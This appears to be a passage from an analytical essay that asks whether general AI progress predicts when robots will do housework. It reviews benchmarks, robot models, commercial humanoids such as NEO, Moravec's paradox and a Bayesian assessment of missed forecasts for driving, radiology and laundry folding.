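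So robots could do those tasks without a sense of touch, at least occasionally. But Brooks was mainly criticising Figure and Tesla for relying on video of people, while Physical Intelligence had used teleoperated robots, whose data include motor commands. Cameras also don't help much when a hand is out of sight, such as when someone feels for keys at the bottom of a bag. Holson says nobody knows yet how robots will do that. Tedrake, who argued for data in the debate, also thinks robots need to sense force and touch.

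Most of these robots learn a rule that turns what their sensors detect now into the next movement. Brooks's second claim is that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. Physical Intelligence's model already does some planning. Before choosing movements, it can break "clean up the kitchen" into steps such as picking up a plate.

The model also worked with very little memory. When Patel turned a pair of shorts inside out, the robot turned them the right way before folding them, even though its memory covered only about the last second. Levine compares this to an expert swimmer, who doesn't have to think about each stroke. But a robot cleaning a whole house has to remember which rooms it has finished, and Levine accepts that better memory will be important.

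### Falls, hands and batteries

Brooks also thinks full-sized walking robots are unsafe near people. Most balance by using powerful motors to move their legs quickly when they start to tip. If one falls anyway, its fast-moving metal limbs may hit someone.

Small robots can make full-sized ones seem safer than they are. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much, so its limbs have eight times the energy at the same speed. It also falls twice as far, so a fall releases 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, but most kitchens are too small for that.

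An emergency stop doesn't solve this, because cutting power to a balancing robot's motors, as the red button on an industrial robot does, can make it fall on whoever pressed the button. Brooks faced a similar problem with the arms of an earlier factory robot. The company's engineers designed a circuit that used the current from the moving motors to brake them, so the arms didn't drop suddenly. According to Brooks, nobody has yet found an equivalent for a two-legged robot.

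A reader who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that robots can work in separate areas until they are safe around people. The reader called 24 months a conservative estimate for reaching that point in industry. Keeping robots and people apart is harder in a home, because a family can't stay out of the kitchen whenever the robot is cooking.

Holson prefers to put a robot's arms and head on a wheeled base, which is much safer because it stays upright when the power fails. However, an ordinary wheeled base can't climb stairs. Lighter humanoids would also do less damage, and Brooks notes that many companies are now making them. But they can't carry much and aren't strong enough to help an elderly person out of bed.

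Robot hands are another limit. The most common robot hand still has two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers with enough strength and durability for industrial use. Physical Intelligence's robot could peel an orange only with a tool, and its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, a hardware problem that more training data would not have fixed.

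Still, simple grippers have done much more than Holson expected, so it is hard to know which chores need better hands. He has since set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including putting on a duvet cover and sorting five playing cards while holding them. He allows robots ten times as long as a person takes, or 46 minutes for the duvet cover.

In January 2026 Brooks said that humanoid robots' batteries lasted only minutes, although 1X advertises about four hours for NEO. Battery life is probably a smaller problem in a home than in a factory, since a household robot can recharge between chores.

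### Moravec's paradox

AI is better at mathematics than at housework, which many roboticists see as an example of Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while he thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find mathematics hard because they have had little time to evolve an ability for it, so it need not be hard for a machine.

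Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that evolution must have improved the brain's general structure and ways of learning. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the genome has only about three billion letters, far too few to specify them all. Erdil expects the biggest improvements in skills that are both very old and important for survival and reproduction.

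Most people are similarly good at such skills, which makes them seem easy. People differ much more in mathematical ability. Erdil takes a large gap between the best people and the average person at a task as a sign that AI will automate it early. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate research, mathematics and software engineering before plumbing, car repair and surgery. AI has advanced in roughly that order since then.

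But we would expect much the same order from the amount of available data, because there is plenty of text about programming and very little data on plumbers' hand movements. Physical Intelligence treats Moravec's paradox as mainly a shortage of data. The history of object recognition in AI supports this explanation. Animals have recognised objects for hundreds of millions of years, yet AI became good at recognising them soon after 2012, once researchers trained neural networks on large photo collections using fast chips.

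The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* uses the same example and makes a more basic objection, that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks are easy for both, 40 are hard for both, and the other 20 are easy for one and hard for the other. Someone who studies only those 20 will find that everything easy for people is hard for computers, and vice versa.

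This is a good reason not to use the paradox as a general forecasting rule, but robots do lag at handling objects. The essay also argues that AI is still far from replacing human experts in open-ended work such as scientific research. AI's recent mathematical discoveries weaken that argument, although a proof is much easier to check than most scientific work.

The cost of hardware may also explain part of the lag. In *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a discussion on a robotics forum, one contributor points out that anyone can develop software on a $2,000 laptop, while experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at about $100,000. Posa describes recent commercial investment as unprecedented, so if a lack of funding was the main obstacle, robots should now improve quickly.

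These explanations matter for the two models of progress. If housework is a harder problem, as the evolutionary explanation suggests, general AI progress could still solve it later. If the main obstacle is missing data, someone has to collect it. Physical Intelligence's comparison supports the missing-data explanation. An ordinary vision-language model trained on demonstrations of Holson's tasks completed none of them, while the company's model, which had already learned from a wide range of robot data, succeeded about half the time.

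## Household robots: how far pretrained models carry over to new homes

Housework is the most direct test of whether general AI progress carries over to physical work, because many new robot controllers are general AI models with a part added for movement. If the general-factor model is right, replacing a robot's general model with a stronger one should make it better at chores, even in a new home. Researchers have tried this several times, with mixed results.

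### How a vision-language model controls a robot

To put a mug in the sink, a robot has to understand the instruction, recognise the mug and the sink, and move its arm. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can do the first two. Developers add the third by training the model, or a second network attached to it, on recordings of robots at work. They call the result a vision-language-action model. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind use this design. 1X instead starts from a model that generates video, and Generalist starts from a huge collection of real robot recordings.

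*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way of using a vision-language model to control a robot. The model turns the camera images and the instruction into long lists of numbers. Normally it would go on to write an answer, but the researchers stop it halfway and pass the numbers to a second network, the action head, which also receives the positions of the robot's joints. The action head outputs a short sequence of movements, perhaps 16 steps, and the robot carries out the first eight before looking again.

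The action head learns from demonstrations by a method called flow matching. Take a recorded sequence of movements, A, and a random sequence, ε. The researchers mix them:

> mixed sequence = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network takes the mixed sequence as input and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the random movements to the recorded ones. When the robot is working, the network starts with random movements and shifts them in the predicted direction in four steps, which produces movements like those in the demonstrations.

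Generating a movement from a random starting point is better than predicting the average demonstration. If half the demonstrators reached to the left of a vase and half to the right, the average movement would hit the vase. Different random starting points lead the network to one side or the other.

The general model therefore supplies recognition and language understanding, while the movements come from robot data. How much a better general model helps depends on how much of the difficulty is in recognition and language rather than in movement.

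### What robots could do in early 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded the best available robot for each of 14 tasks. Their five grades range from performing fragments of a task to commercial use.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, with severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash; connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects |
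| Validated in lab | Most of the task works well enough to consider real use | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting packages |
| Pilot deployment | Companies use robots for it in a few places | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do it commercially and it pays | Picking mixed items in a warehouse; manoeuvring underwater |

None of the six household tasks had reached the pilot stage. The missing skills were often mundane parts of a chore. Figure's robot could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but handled only larger items, not forks or knives. Tesla's robot could drop a trash bag into an outdoor bin, but no robot had shown it could pull the bag out of an indoor bin and tie it.

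Robots had made the most progress on laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics had the best evidence from real work. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. Its robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard.

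About 2,000 towels were still rejected, which hardly matters in a commercial laundry because someone can refold them. Towels are also nearly all alike, whereas a household's washing basket can contain children's socks, a fitted sheet and a jumper that is inside out. DYNA had not deployed its robots on such mixed laundry.

Rivière and Denain concluded that the main bottleneck is transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Robots were also two to ten times slower than people at most chores, but slowness matters less when a robot works while its owner is out.

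There is some evidence that broad pretraining helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model, adapted to each task, with models trained from scratch on a single task. Across 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task. Because the institute still adapted the model to each task, the comparison supports pretraining as a starting point but doesn't show that it can replace data on the chore itself.

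### How much carries over to a new home

The best-known test of transfer used π0.5, a model Physical Intelligence released in April 2025. The company trained it on data from about 104 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. The company then had robots put things in a drawer, put clothes in a laundry basket and move dishes to the sink in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home.

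Rivière and Denain report that in controlled tests, π0.5 did almost as well as a model trained in the test rooms. So after training on data from about a hundred homes, working in an unfamiliar room was no longer the main difficulty, at least for simple tidying. The robot often failed at its first attempt, even in familiar rooms.

Adapting to a new room may be easier than other kinds of transfer. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested how well robots cope with objects in unusual states, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it. The state of objects varies from day to day in the same kitchen, so a robot that has learned the room still encounters unusual ones.

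Precise tasks are even harder. Physical Intelligence averaged a success rate of about 52% on Holson's tasks after training on demonstrations of each one. In the company's videos, the robot oriented its key correctly without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain think this suggests it had learned those particular locks, and nobody showed it opening a different one.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues used more than 40,000 demonstrations to look for a general rule for how many places a robot needs to train in. They found that a robot's shortfall from a perfect score in a new place followed a power law in the number of places and objects it had trained on. Training on new places and objects helped much more than repeating demonstrations in the same ones. Once a robot had enough demonstrations in one kitchen, more from that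 kitchen added very little.

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the number of training homes cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves the rate. A robot that fails 20% of the time after training in 100 homes would fail 10% of the time after 1,000, and would need about two million homes to get down to 1%. A company can therefore make quick early progress in unfamiliar homes and still be a long way from a dependable product.

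Generalist reported a similar pattern in November 2025 for models trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation. But the company measured how accurately a model predicted recorded movements, which is easier to improve than the number of chores a robot finishes in an unfamiliar home.

More recent results are consistent with real but incomplete transfer. Figure's robots completed a little over half of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a much lower success rate, 12%, from Stanford's AI Index. Success rates for "household tasks" depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since a robot can fold nearly every T-shirt it is given and still be unable to make a salad.

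### How errors add up over a long chore

Even a robot that does each step well can be bad at finishing a chore. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the chore, then:

> chance of finishing the chore = pⁿ

| Steps | 95% success per step | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |

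DYNA's 99.4% success rate at folding napkins is weak evidence of how well its robot would do kitchen chores. A badly folded napkin doesn't affect the next one, so the robot can keep up that rate all day. But clearing up after dinner might easily involve 50 steps, and if they depend on each other, a robot with the same success rate at each step would complete the whole chore only 74% of the time.

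The formula assumes that a step is no harder after nine others than at the start. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is slightly too optimistic. In one of their simulators, a robot had to complete five short tasks in a row. Their best model finished the first task in 94% of 1,000 sequences and all five in 71%, while the formula predicts 75%. An older model, OpenVLA, finished the first task in 79% and all five in 25%, while the formula predicts 31%. One likely reason is that each task leaves the arm and the objects in positions that the training data didn't cover.

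The formula underestimates the success rate of a robot that can recognise a failure and try again. If each step works 95% of the time and the robot can retry a failed step once, a step fails only once in 400 times, and a ten-step chore succeeds 97.5% of the time. Improving recovery can therefore help more than improving the first attempt.

General-purpose models have helped robots recover from mistakes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as a robot controller. On RoboDojo, a set of difficult two-armed tasks, its success rate roughly tripled to 81.9% when the researchers allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps, because it used many of the extra steps to correct its mistakes.

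Some mistakes cannot be corrected. In one trial a cup tipped over and the liquid ran across the table, and in another a part fell on the floor out of reach. The model could also undo its own work. After hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to adjust one earcup and pulled them off the stand.

### Whether a stronger general model makes a better robot

The simplest way to test the general-factor model is to attach the same action head to different vision-language models, train each combination on the same demonstrations and compare the robots. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly this test in January 2026. The vision-language models' general test scores predicted robot performance in only one of the three simulators.

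Their other results help explain why. A robot trained without vision-language pretraining did very badly in two of the simulators, so general models do contribute something essential. But extra ability in the general model often made no difference. A model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) beat a related one with about 30 billion in all three simulators. Training a model to answer questions about robot scenes, or to point at objects in them, made it no better at controlling a robot.

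Vision seems to be the weak point. When Zhang and colleagues kept the image-processing part of a model unchanged during robot training, performance fell sharply. When they first trained that part of one model to predict recorded robot movements and then kept it unchanged, success in one simulator rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. Ordinary training rewards a model much more for recognizing that a picture contains a mug than for locating the handle exactly, which a robot must do to grasp it.

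*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports a similar result from real robots. Larger general models were not consistently better, and only one of the three models tried, PaliGemma 2, ever folded a shirt.

Both studies used fairly small models. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues compared a 552-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with five models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives success rates for three of their tests. The first used familiar table-top tasks, the second repeated them in changed surroundings, and the third used simulated kitchens that were not in the training data.

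| General model | Familiar tasks | Changed surroundings | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 90.4% | 24.2% | 45.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 83.2% | 20.6% | 42.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 88.6% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 95.2% | 19.2% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.8% | 47.8% | 54.9% |

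The largest model did best on all three tests, and by the widest margin when the surroundings changed. It also needed much less robot data. With ten demonstrations of each familiar task, it succeeded 87.8% of the time, slightly more than a 2-billion-parameter model that had 50. With 50 demonstrations each, a 32-billion-parameter model caught up on those tasks, but in the new kitchens the largest model's lead grew with more data. If this holds up, progress in general AI directly reduces the shortage of robot data, as someone who holds the general-factor model would hope.

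The table doesn't show a steady benefit from size, however. From 2 to 32 billion parameters, the Qwen model improved on familiar tasks, but its performance in changed surroundings fell by half. The gain comes entirely from the DeepSeek model in the last row, which differs from the others in more than size. Another company built it, its internal design is different, and it received more than twice as much input for each decision. The researchers also kept every general model fixed during robot training, which Zhang and colleagues found can badly hurt the performance of small models. Most developers would adjust a small model during this training, so the gap in practice may be narrower.

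Yu and colleagues partly checked this on a real two-armed robot that had to plug a phone charger into a socket. The 552-billion-parameter model succeeded in nine of ten trials, and a 2-billion-parameter model in four. A controller built on the general model inside π0.5, which had already been trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in eight. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket away from its usual position, the three succeeded in eight, five and seven of 15 trials, respectively. The very large general model and the small one trained on robot data performed about equally on this task, and with so few trials, the difference between them could easily be chance.

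### General models in direct control

A laboratory can also skip the action head and let a general-purpose model choose the movements itself, but in July 2026 this barely worked. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave several models control of a simulated arm and tested them on simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. When the best model could also move a marker over the camera image and read the distance to whatever was under it, its success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Much of its trouble was therefore judging position, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

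GPT-6 Astra did far better within a few months. The Chinese robot company Galbot tested it in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten simulated tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them somewhere, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials without any training on those tasks, although OpenAI had built it mainly for other purposes. π0.5, a specialised robot model, succeeded in 18. Astra scored only moderately on the full benchmark, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, so the ten tasks were probably among the easier ones.

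The order reversed on tasks that required delicate finger movements, where π0.5 did better than Astra. Galbot graded partial progress on ten tasks for two simulated hands, using a scale from 0 to 100. Astra alone averaged 16.6, and π0.5, trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, averaged 44.2. Together they averaged 61.6, with Astra correcting or replacing only about 12% of π0.5's movements.

Supervision helped here, but it usually made the arm perform worse in Berman and colleagues' tests at Anthropic. Part of the difference may be that Berman and colleagues mostly used tasks their specialised model could already do well, which left a supervisor more room to lower performance than to raise it.

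*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested Astra's control of eight real robots, giving it written instructions about each machine but no demonstrations.

| Task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one robot arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding its way and searching, on one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

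Eleven failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%, so we can't tell from them how far away plug insertion is. But Yu and colleagues' robots, which had demonstrations of a very similar task, succeeded up to nine times in ten. The robots and plugs were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that general ability is now enough for moving solid objects about, while tasks that depend on precise contact still need their own data.

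Astra is also very slow. RoboDojo's time limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement per task, but attempts took an average of 55 minutes of computation. The simulator paused while the model computed, but events in a real kitchen would continue. A humanoid robot controlled by Astra spent about 90% of each run waiting for its next instruction. On one of the longer simulated tests, a single attempt cost roughly $9 and took nearly two hours.

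The researchers built a simulated flat where time keeps passing, and asked Astra in ordinary language to do things such as make breakfast. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds late, and the egg burned. It opened the refrigerator to put milk away, then left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap, which had to be turned, until the sink overflowed. These are a few examples rather than a measured failure rate.

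Some of these problems should shrink as general models get faster and cheaper. Yu and colleagues' design already avoids most of the delay by using the large model's understanding of the scene without waiting for the model to reason in words. It produces a set of movements in about a fifth of a second, but needs four data-centre chips. Faster reasoning wouldn't necessarily help with the plug. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), another evaluation of Astra, found that it could use touch-sensor readings to correct its movements, but concluded that safe, efficient and reliable action remained a challenge.

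The π0.5 model used in the comparisons also dates from April 2025. Physical Intelligence released a successor, π0.7, in April 2026, so a specialised model trained with the latest methods might close some of the gap on the easier tasks.

### NEO and other robots for sale

The first general-purpose robots sold for the home depend heavily on human operators. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that 1X planned to put NEO into American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Operators would control it at first, which raises questions about privacy. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. It is unclear how many households have one.

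Accounts also differ on how much NEO does alone. Dolejš's report says it can do basic chores, but Rivière and Denain thought a video of it watering plants did not look autonomous. The most useful figure would be the minutes of operator time per hour of housework, because the business depends on it. If operators earn $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 33 hours of their time, or a little over an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot.

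Remote control benefits 1X because each chore an operator does can become training data from a real, messy home, the kind of data Lin, Hu and colleagues found most valuable. The operators' share of the work will fall if the robot learns quickly enough; otherwise, 1X will have to keep paying people to do the chores remotely, which is expensive.

NEO's hardware has since improved. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands that sense touch, control how hard they grip and resist water. These features address several of the problems with lifting a wet glass, but Vargas notes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

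Other companies' robots are either expensive or unfinished. Rivière and Denain put Figure's humanoid at $130,000 and a two-armed wheeled robot from the Chinese company Galaxea at $40,000. A humanoid from Unitree, another Chinese company, costs only $13,500, but when a developer programmed one to water plants, it poured some water on the leaves and the floor. A home robot from the company Sunday was still in early testing.

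NEO's price would be reasonable if the robot did housework reliably. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market at around $20,000. An American household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover $20,000 in a little over two years if the robot fully replaced the cleaner.

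## What the missed forecasts show about general-factor models

The missed deadlines in driving, radiology and housework may be strong evidence against forecasting from general AI progress, depending on why the deadlines were missed and whether anyone had based them on general progress.

### Four explanations for the misses

The general-factor model could be wrong, or it could be right and the forecasters could have misjudged how these fields relate to the general trend. The table compares four explanations with what happened.

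| Explanation | What it explains | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| There is no useful general factor | AI proved theorems decades earlier than researchers expected, while laundry folding ran late | General-purpose models quickly got better at reading difficult scans and at moving solid objects with robot arms |
| There is a general factor, but these domains respond to it weakly | Stronger general models often made no better robots, and engineers still had to collect data on each hard task | The fast gains on scans; the shortage of radiologists even where software reads well |
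| The trend is the same, but the work needs much higher reliability | Cars gave perfect demonstrations years before anyone could remove the driver | Laundry folding ran late although a badly folded shirt hurts nobody |
| The capability arrived, but deployment lagged | Hospitals kept their radiologists after software matched them on some tasks | No robot could clean a kitchen, and in 2021 no software could read every kind of scan |

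It has become hard to argue that no useful general factor exists. General-purpose models quickly approached radiologists' accuracy on difficult scans, and GPT-6 Astra moves solid objects well with robot arms. The developers may have added medical images or robot footage to their training data, but neither field was their main target.

The need for high reliability fits driving best. Even in software, requiring higher reliability adds a noticeable delay. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads its 50% and 80% time horizons off the same fitted curve, and that the 80% horizon is always much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, the horizons were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. That tenfold gap is a little over three doublings. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, anyone who needs 80% reliability has to wait about ten months longer than the 50%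 horizon suggests, and a taxi has to be far more reliable than 80%.

Reliability doesn't explain the laundry, though. The Berkeley robot of 2010 folded towels reliably, but far too slowly.

Slow deployment explains much of what happened in radiology, where insurers, regulators and payment rules favour a human reader. But the software was also late. Hinton's five-year forecast ran out in 2021, when programs could match specialists only on particular tasks.

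A weak response to general progress fits housework best, but it is hard to distinguish from a bottleneck because in both cases the field moves slowly unless somebody works on it directly. A change in the speed of general progress would help distinguish them, since only the general-factor model predicts that every domain will speed up when general progress does.

General progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Since then, progress has also sped up on some of the lagging tasks, including reading difficult scans and picking up objects. Others, such as inserting a plug or reducing how often Waymo's cars need remote help, show no sign of faster progress.

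This suggests that "driving" and "housework" each cover tasks that respond differently to general AI progress. Recognising a mug or noticing that a road is closed probably improves a lot with general progress, while pushing a plug into a socket seems to improve much less. A forecast of when robots will do housework would then depend on the part of each chore that is slowest to improve.

### How far three misses should move a forecaster

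Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a miss should count:

> odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under one model ÷ its chance under the other)

Suppose someone thinks the general-factor model and the bottleneck model are equally likely, and that a forecast technology has a 60% chance of arriving on time under the general-factor model and a 10% chance under the bottleneck model. A miss then has a 40% chance under the general-factor model and a 90% chance under the bottleneck model. After one miss, the odds are 4 to 9, so the probability of the general-factor model falls from 50% to 31%.

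| What happened | Probability of the general-factor model |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One arrival on time | 86% |
| One miss | 31% |
| Two independent misses | 16% |
| Three independent misses | 8% |
| Three misses with a shared cause | 29% |

If a technology had arrived on time, this person would have changed their view more than they do after a miss, because on-time arrival is very unlikely under the bottleneck model.

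The three misses were not independent, so they are weaker evidence against the general-factor model than three independent misses, which would nearly rule it out. Many of the forecasters had watched the same leap in image recognition after 2012, and the executives among them faced investors who liked early dates. If one forecast went wrong for those reasons, the others probably would too, whichever model is right. In the last row, each miss after the first is assumed to have a 90% chance under the general-factor model and a 95% chance under the bottleneck model. Because these chances are so similar, the second and third misses lower the probability of the general-factor model only from 31% to 29%.

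The 60% estimate matters even more than the assumption of independence. It is right only if someone who believed in the general-factor model in 2016 should have expected these technologies by their deadlines. If that person should have given each one only a 20% chance, one miss lowers the model's probability from 50% to 47%, and three independent misses lower it to 41%. Musk's missed deadline for a coast-to-coast drive would then be much stronger evidence about Musk's forecasting than about general AI progress.

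### Whether the early forecasts were a fair test

There are good reasons to choose a figure well below 60%. The forecasts of 2015 to 2017 came before general-purpose models existed. A network that sorted photographs couldn't answer a question or write a program, so there was hardly any general capability to extrapolate from. Hinton and Musk each extrapolated within a narrow skill, Hinton from sorting photographs to reading X-rays, and Musk from a car that could handle some roads to one that could handle all of them.

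*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes how different AI was between 2012 and 2019. Most systems learned to predict labels from examples that people had labelled, and economists began to describe AI as a machine for making predictions. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention mathematics, programming or answering questions.

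Erdil thinks that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do yet, he prefers to reason from the resources the human brain uses to learn them. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a system to human level on a cognitive task. AI companies passed that amount in about 2023. He thinks that for most tasks they also have as much data as a person sees, so they lack only a learning method as efficient as the brain's.

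Erdil then estimates when somebody might find one. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find the brain's method, and he puts the total computing done on AI so far at up to 10³⁰ operations. That leaves at least 15 factors of ten to search. If the method is equally likely to be found at any of them, and the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding it by then is about three in 15, or 20%. He halves this because the model may be wrong, but adds that the true chance is probably higher, since companies can make up for a worse method with more computing.

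This is a very pure general-factor argument, because it holds that one discovery would let AI do every cognitive task. Three missed deadlines are only weak evidence against it. It also predicts that perception and movement will come late, since evolution has made people unusually efficient at them. But its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely, which nobody can check. The claim about data also fits housework poorly, because a child learns to handle objects partly by touch, and most robot recordings contain no touch data.

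The objection about narrow AI is a good one, but if forecasts from before about 2020 are not a fair test, the general-factor model has hardly had one in these fields, and it has neither passed nor failed one yet. Musk's promise in July 2025 of driverless rides for probably half the US population failed within months, but he has missed so many dates that another miss is little evidence about the model. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave better than even odds that AI could fold laundry within ten years, and that deadline is still seven years away.

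### When a miss is only a delay

The public could ride in a driverless taxi in Phoenix about three years after the date Brin forecast. Counting that forecast the same as one for a technology that never arrived loses information. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electric power, but that delay doesn't mean people were wrong to expect electric factories.

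The Bayesian example can allow for delays by splitting the misses in two. The probabilities below are again only illustrative.

| Outcome | Chance under the general-factor model | Chance under the bottleneck model | Probability of the general-factor model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Late by up to ten years | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| Later still, or never | 10% | 50% | 17% |

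Someone whose estimate fell to 31% when Brin's deadline passed would move back up to 43% after seeing driverless taxis in Phoenix. The survey's median date for laundry was early 2022, so the ten years run until 2032, and nobody can yet tell which of the lower two rows applies.

This works only if people agree beforehand on what counts as arriving. If the forecast was for a car that drives anywhere, service in 14 cities doesn't meet it, and the Phoenix service certainly didn't. A defender of the general-factor model also has to say how long a delay the model allows. Without a limit, no delay could count against the model, and the model would be useless to anyone who has to decide by a certain date.

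### Forecasts that proved too slow

The famous misses are a selected sample, and people have also underestimated progress in mathematics and programming. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50%, which they had not expected until about 2025.

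In early 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their probabilities that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress in AI, said at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Events with an 8% chance do happen, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 had also expected AI to succeed in the Putnam competition decades later than it did.

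Even a forecast that many readers found alarmingly fast may have been too slow. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, AI speeds up AI research until AI far surpasses people. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November the real speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

Some older pessimism rested on the same kind of extrapolation as the optimism about cars. Erdil describes how the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far their field had come in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do a job only if a programmer could write down rules for every situation, an assumption that deep learning soon disproved.

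These cases refute the idea that AI forecasts are always too optimistic. But if anything, they make the late arrivals harder for the general-factor model to explain. General progress was probably faster than researchers had assumed in 2016, yet laundry folding still arrived later than they forecast. The researchers must have overestimated how much general progress helps with folding laundry, or underestimated how hard the task is.

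In the fields that beat the forecasts, a computer can easily check the answers. Frey and Osborne had expected computers to do best where success is easy to measure. Erdil thinks they were partly right for the wrong reason, since a clear measure of success lets developers train a model by rewarding good answers. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes a similar point about law, where AI can't write a million arguments and immediately find out which are good. Housework has the same problem. This pattern fits the bottleneck model well, with the lack of easy checking as one possible bottleneck.

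It also means a lagging field could change quickly if somebody removed the obstacle. The essay warns that people take false comfort from the idea that robotics is hard. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, long before they had the chips that made computer vision suddenly work. A forecaster in 2010 could have pointed to a long record of disappointing vision systems, and robotics could be in a similar position now.

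### Whether automated AI research would clear the physical obstacles

A forecaster can accept that these bottlenecks exist and still expect AI to remove them soon. If AI takes over most AI research, it could design better robot controllers and simulators, find training methods that need less data, and perhaps design better robot hands. General progress would then help the lagging fields indirectly, by speeding up the work on each.

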